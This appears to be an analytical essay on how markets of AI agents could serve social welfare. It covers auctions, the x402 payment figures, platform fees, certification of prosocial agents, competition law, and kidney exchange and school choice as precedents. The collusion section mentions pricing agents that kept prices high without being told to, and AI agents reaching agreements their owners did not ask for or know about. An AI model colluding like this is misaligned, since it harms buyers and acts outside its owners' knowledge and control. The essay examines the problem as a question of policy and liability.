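Suppose two users start with 100 tokens each. A computing slot is worth 80 tokens to the first user and 60 to the second, and access to a dataset is worth 20 to the first and 40 to the second. The first buys the slot for 50 and the second buys the dataset for 20:

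| | Values own share at | Values the other's share at |
|---|---|---|
| First user (slot and 50 tokens) | 80 + 50 = 130 | 20 + 80 = 100 |
| Second user (dataset and 80 tokens) | 40 + 80 = 120 | 60 + 50 = 110 |

Neither user envies the other. If the slot had sold for only 30, the second user would have valued the first user's share at 130, and the auction would have failed the test.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid better with the same budget, and that people without agents need some other way to be heard. They would also allow a version of the test in which the agents do the comparing. That version seems too weak, because an agent that has misunderstood its user may accept a share the user dislikes. Equal budgets also give a rich owner little reason to take part if they can buy the same computing power elsewhere with dollars.

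Tomašev and colleagues also propose "mission economies", in which the market rewards agents for progress towards a shared goal, such as cutting plastic pollution. The term comes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on public policy, and they report that such missions have yet to deliver in many of the areas where people have proposed them. Critics say that missions oversimplify problems, rely too much on government direction, draw on too few people's views, favour particular companies and harm other goals. Rewarding agents for results without prescribing a solution would help reduce the favouritism, but someone would still have to choose the goal and how to measure progress towards it.

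All of this requires a good deal of infrastructure:

- **Identity:** each agent has a permanent identifier with cryptographic keys. To claim a personal budget, its owner must also prove that they are one unique human being, so that nobody collects a thousand budgets.
- **Reputation:** a marketplace signs a record of what a seller's agent has delivered, and a later buyer can check the signature. The buyer then has to trust only the marketplace.
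- **Oversight:** software watches trades as they happen, a second automated layer freezes suspicious ones, and people judge the hardest cases.

### Closed platforms and an open web of agents

In his interview with The Dong-A Ilbo, Rothschild describes two ways the market could develop. In an "agentic walled garden", a large platform lets agents deal with each other only inside its own system. His example is the service agents that Meta introduced on Facebook and Instagram business pages in 2025, which talk only to users of those platforms. In an open "web of agents", any agent can deal with any other, so a restaurant's agent could take a booking from a customer's agent without a reservation app.

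Rothschild expects an open web to weaken platforms that keep customers by making it hard to leave, and he expects those platforms to resist with technical and contractual barriers. MIT Sloan's *Who will own the AI agent economy?* describes a research initiative, Project NANDA, that is trying to get ahead of these platforms by working on shared registries and ways for agents to identify and find each other.

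According to Tech Times, Amazon keeps search, payment and delivery inside its own system, while Google's Universal Commerce Protocol lets retailers run their own checkout and keep their customer data. *SYLVA* (2026) argues that some services will resist being absorbed into a single closed app. For instance, a hospital and an insurer have conflicting interests, and privacy rules forbid them to pool their data, so each needs its own agent.

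Openness also has a drawback for social welfare. A closed platform can make everyone inside it follow a rule, such as the fee on the shared tool, but it can also keep the proceeds. An open web lets users go elsewhere, including agents who want to avoid the fee. Tomašev and colleagues want open standards together with registration and oversight, which would keep some power to exclude without giving it to one company.

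### What agents pay for so far

The most widely used system for agent payments is x402, which Coinbase launched in May 2025. When an agent requests something that costs money, the server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token tied to the dollar, and repeats its request. The agent needs no account and no human approval.

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count by the analytics company Chainalysis of x402 payments on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 activity. The running total rose from about 1,500 in the middle of 2025 to more than 138 million in the third quarter of 2026. TRM Labs' *Who's actually paying?* also counts payments on two other blockchains, and Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* uses an adjusted figure.

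| Source | Payments | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grigera Naón, citing Chainalysis | Over 138 million | Not given | Over 87% below 10 cents |
| TRM Labs | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Visa | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |

The counts cover different periods and blockchains, but all show a very large number of very small payments. Even the largest value is tiny for a payment system with more than a year of use. Visa also reports that the Machine Payments Protocol, a rival system it helped build, settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks.

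Some of the activity may not be real commerce. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, warn against treating the number of settlements as a measure of adoption, because an interested party can manufacture them. Someone who sent the same cent back and forth between two of their own wallets a million times would add $10,000 to the recorded total. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, a post by an investor in the field, compares a reported $24 million over 30 days with roughly $3 million visible on the blockchain before such trades are removed.

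Repeat deposits are the better evidence of real use. About 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days, up from about 71% a year earlier. Most purchases are for software tools such as web search. Ordinary shopping has been less successful. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT's Instant Checkout in March 2026. Tech Times reports that only about 12 of Shopify's millions of merchants had started using it by then.

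Marketplaces for agents also exist, but their rules are weak. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) finds that the marketplace Agentverse has payments and star ratings but no automated pricing, no enforceable service guarantees and no check on who is behind an agent. *ASTELD* (2026) describes ClawHub, where people have published more than 40,000 skills for agents to use, and judges that the risks there are growing faster than the means of controlling them.

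### Payment and identity without a rule for sharing

Aldridge sorts the main open standards by the question each one answers:

| Question | Standard |
|---|---|
| Can the agent reach the resource? | Model Context Protocol |
| Can it pay? | x402 |
| Who is it, and how has it behaved? | ERC-8004 |
| Who gets the resource if many agents want it? | None yet |

Other standards fill in details of the middle two rows. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signatures to record what a person authorised and what the merchant offered. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that these signatures don't show that the cart matched what the person had asked for. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) models four payment systems mathematically, identifies missing links between the stages of a purchase, and sets out 18 security principles. A payment could follow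 all 18 and still go to an agent that is the wrong choice for social welfare.

If no other rule applies, a server's last computing slot will probably go to whichever agent pays first. Financial markets have had this problem for years. Traders spend heavily to be a few microseconds faster than their rivals, which creates little value for anyone else. One remedy is to collect all the orders that arrive within a short interval and treat them as simultaneous in a single auction. Aldridge shows that this has a drawback, because there are no trades between auctions for anyone to learn from. When Taiwan's stock exchange replaced these auctions with continuous trading in 2020, trading conditions improved for small and medium-sized companies.

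Aldridge also proposes a method for sharing out scarce goods without money. Each agent reports how much its user cares about a few features, such as battery life and sound quality, and the method matches users to products along the single scale that best captures how the products differ. In a simulation with ten shoppers and ten headphones, the method reached 99.1% of the highest possible total utility. But one shopper ended up worse off than under a random draw and could have done better by misreporting. The result also reached only about 0.27% of the maximum on a measure based on the product of everyone's gains. The last row of the table therefore remains unresolved.

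### Joining a platform that charges a fee

An owner can have a reason to join a platform that charges for the shared tool even if a competing platform doesn't, because the charge can make the tool less crowded. Suppose 20 owners choose between two platforms, each with its own copy of the shared tool, and anyone can instead use a private tool that takes 11 minutes. If both platforms are free, ten owners join each and every job takes 10 minutes.

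Now one platform charges the fee of 5.5 minutes' worth and returns the money to its members in equal shares. Twelve owners end up there:

| Platform and tool | Number of owners | Minutes each bears, after fee and refund |
|---|---|---|
| Fee platform, shared tool | 5 | 8.21 |
| Fee platform, private tool | 7 | 8.71 |
| Free platform, shared tool | 8 | 8.00 |

Everyone does better than before, and nobody gains by moving, because a ninth user would slow the free platform's tool to 9 minutes. The fee platform could keep fees worth 0.25 minutes per member to cover its costs without losing anyone. If it kept all the fees, its members would do barely better than if they worked alone. The platform would also have to stop owners from registering extra agents just to collect refunds.

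The result is very different if both platforms give access to the same tool. Suppose nine of the original ten owners belong to the fee platform and the tenth uses the free one. Five agents use the tool as before, but the outsider bears only 5 minutes while the members bear 8.33 on average. The members then have a reason to leave too, and once they all have, every job takes 10 minutes again. The fee therefore has to apply at the tool itself, so whoever controls the tool has to agree to it.

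Size doesn't guarantee that a platform can keep its members, either. Tomašev and colleagues cite a traffic model in which a planner controls most of the vehicles but has no strategy that both makes taking part worthwhile for everyone and holds up against competition.

### Getting owners to accept a prosocial agent

Persuading owners to use prosocial agents is harder. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, an owner whose opponent always cooperates gets 0 with a selfish agent and −1 with a prosocial one. Certification can reverse this incentive if certified agents cooperate only with each other. Two certified agents then get −1 each, while a selfish agent that fails certification gets −2 because certified agents defect against it.

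Certification doesn't have to be perfect. If a selfish agent has a probability q of getting a certificate anyway, and everyone else's agent is prosocial and certified, its owner can expect

q × 0 + (1 − q) × (−2) = −2 + 2q

This is worse than −1 when q is below one half. If 20% of selfish agents pass the checks, the expected payoff is −1.6, so an honest certificate is worth up to 0.6 to the owner. With a larger reward for cheating, the checks would need to be stricter.

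Current credentials mostly show who an agent is, and they do so incompletely. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that the open standards don't necessarily tie an agent's identity to a verified person or company, so an agent with a bad record may be able to start again under a new name. Certifying motives is harder, because an owner could have a prosocial agent certified and then change its instructions. A certificate would therefore have to cover the system that is running, and the issuer would need the power to withdraw it.

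A system that requires deposits does not have to judge providers' motives. *SYLVA* mentions providers that put up money and lose it if their work turns out to be faulty. If a provider could gain 3 by cheating and had a 50% chance of getting caught, the deposit would need to be more than 6 for cheating to lose money on average. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) points out that a market must also establish which agents contributed to a result before it pays them. The market must do the same before it confiscates anyone's deposit.

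Making agents prosocial by default is a relatively easy way to get people to join, because many never change default settings. This is why automatic enrolment has been so effective for pensions. But people benefit from staying enrolled in a pension, while a prosocial agent may make its user wait longer, and a competitor could advertise an agent that puts its customers first. The default seems most likely to last if users give up little or if other agents treat them better in return.

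Regulation could also give others a reason to join. Tomašev and colleagues suggest the law could go as far as banning transactions with unregistered agents. They would also treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable body, much as the law treats a company. A platform could gain members by offering protection the law doesn't yet require. Tech Times notes that someone whose agent makes an unauthorised x402 payment can't reverse it through a card company. A promise of refunds might therefore attract more users than a promise to maximise welfare.

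### When cooperation is collusion

Competition law is meant to protect outsiders from harmful cooperation. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law covers both agreements and looser "concerted practices". Sellers that watch each other's prices and independently decide not to undercut one another generally break neither law. The pricing agents that kept prices high without being told to collude might therefore be legal, even though buyers would pay as much as they would to a cartel.

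Using software is no defence if competitors have agreed to coordinate prices. In 2015, a man who sold posters online pleaded guilty in the United States to coordinating prices with rivals through pricing algorithms. It is less clear who is responsible if AI agents reach an agreement that their owners neither asked for nor knew about.

Mediators also have to avoid helping competitors collude. In 2016, the EU's highest court ruled on a Lithuanian booking system that had sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in collusion unless they distanced themselves from it. A platform that recommends a common message format to competing sellers is probably safe, but one that recommends a common price could make all of them part of a cartel.

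The fishing game is a harder case. If five rival companies let their agents agree on a catch limit, they protect the lake but also restrict supply, which tends to raise the price of fish. EU law can exempt an agreement that improves production or distribution, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate it. The companies would have to show that their agreement meets all these conditions, whereas a government could set the same limit as a quota.

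Even a well-established mechanism can be challenged under competition law. In 2002, doctors in the United States sued over the system that matches medical graduates to hospitals, claiming that it held down their pay. Congress passed a law in 2004 stating that taking part in the match does not violate competition law. Designers of agent markets may need similar protection, and lawmakers should ask who would be worse off because of it.

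### Kidneys and school places

Kidney exchange and school choice show that mechanisms with an explicit social aim can work outside a simulation. Many patients have a relative who would give them a kidney but isn't a compatible donor. If one pair has a donor with blood type A and a patient with type B, and another has a type B donor and a type A patient, the two pairs may be able to swap kidneys. Paying for a kidney is illegal in nearly every country, so exchanges can't use prices to match pairs.

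Economists already had a method for trading without money, which Aldridge describes using houses. Each owner points to the house they like best. Owners whose choices form a closed loop trade along it and leave, and the rest repeat the process. This is the only efficient method in which nobody ends up with a house they like less than their own and nobody gains by lying. Kidney exchange also uses loops, along with chains that start with someone who donates a kidney to a stranger.

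In 2004, the economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver published a design for kidney exchange and began working with surgeons in New England to put it into practice. The early exchanges involved only two pairs, because all the operations had to happen at the same time in case a donor backed out. In 2007, Congress confirmed that a swap is not an illegal payment.

School choice had a different problem. Boston used to admit the children who had ranked a school first before considering anyone else. A family that aimed for a popular school and missed could find its second choice already full, so it was often safer to rank a less popular school first. In 2005 the city switched to deferred acceptance, in which each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who then apply to the next school on their lists. A child can still displace someone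 with lower priority at a second-choice school, so families lose nothing by ranking schools honestly. New York had introduced a version for its high schools shortly before, and in its first year there, the number of students sent to a school they hadn't listed fell from about 31,000 to about 3,000.

These designers had advantages that few people building agent markets will have. A school district controls every place it allocates, and families can only rank schools from a list. Success was also easy to measure, by counting transplants or students who got a school they wanted. The districts had already set priorities, such as favoring siblings of current pupils, so the designers did not have to decide who most deserved a place.

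Kidney exchange had a weaker central authority and had trouble getting hospitals to participate fully. A hospital with two patient-donor pairs that could swap with each other had reason to withhold them, because a national exchange might match one with a pair elsewhere and leave the other waiting. Hospitals therefore tended to submit their hardest-to-match pairs, which made the exchange less useful for everybody. Economists have proposed giving hospitals credit for submitting easy-to-match pairs, much as a platform might reward owners for bringing agents that help others.

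This suggests starting with agents that share one resource under one authority. Tomašev and colleagues propose supervised trials of about that size, such as running a university campus's energy grid, managing a city's delivery vehicles or sharing out water in a farming district. A university could measure how much energy its agents saved and which departments didn't get enough. A department that disliked the rules couldn't switch to another grid.
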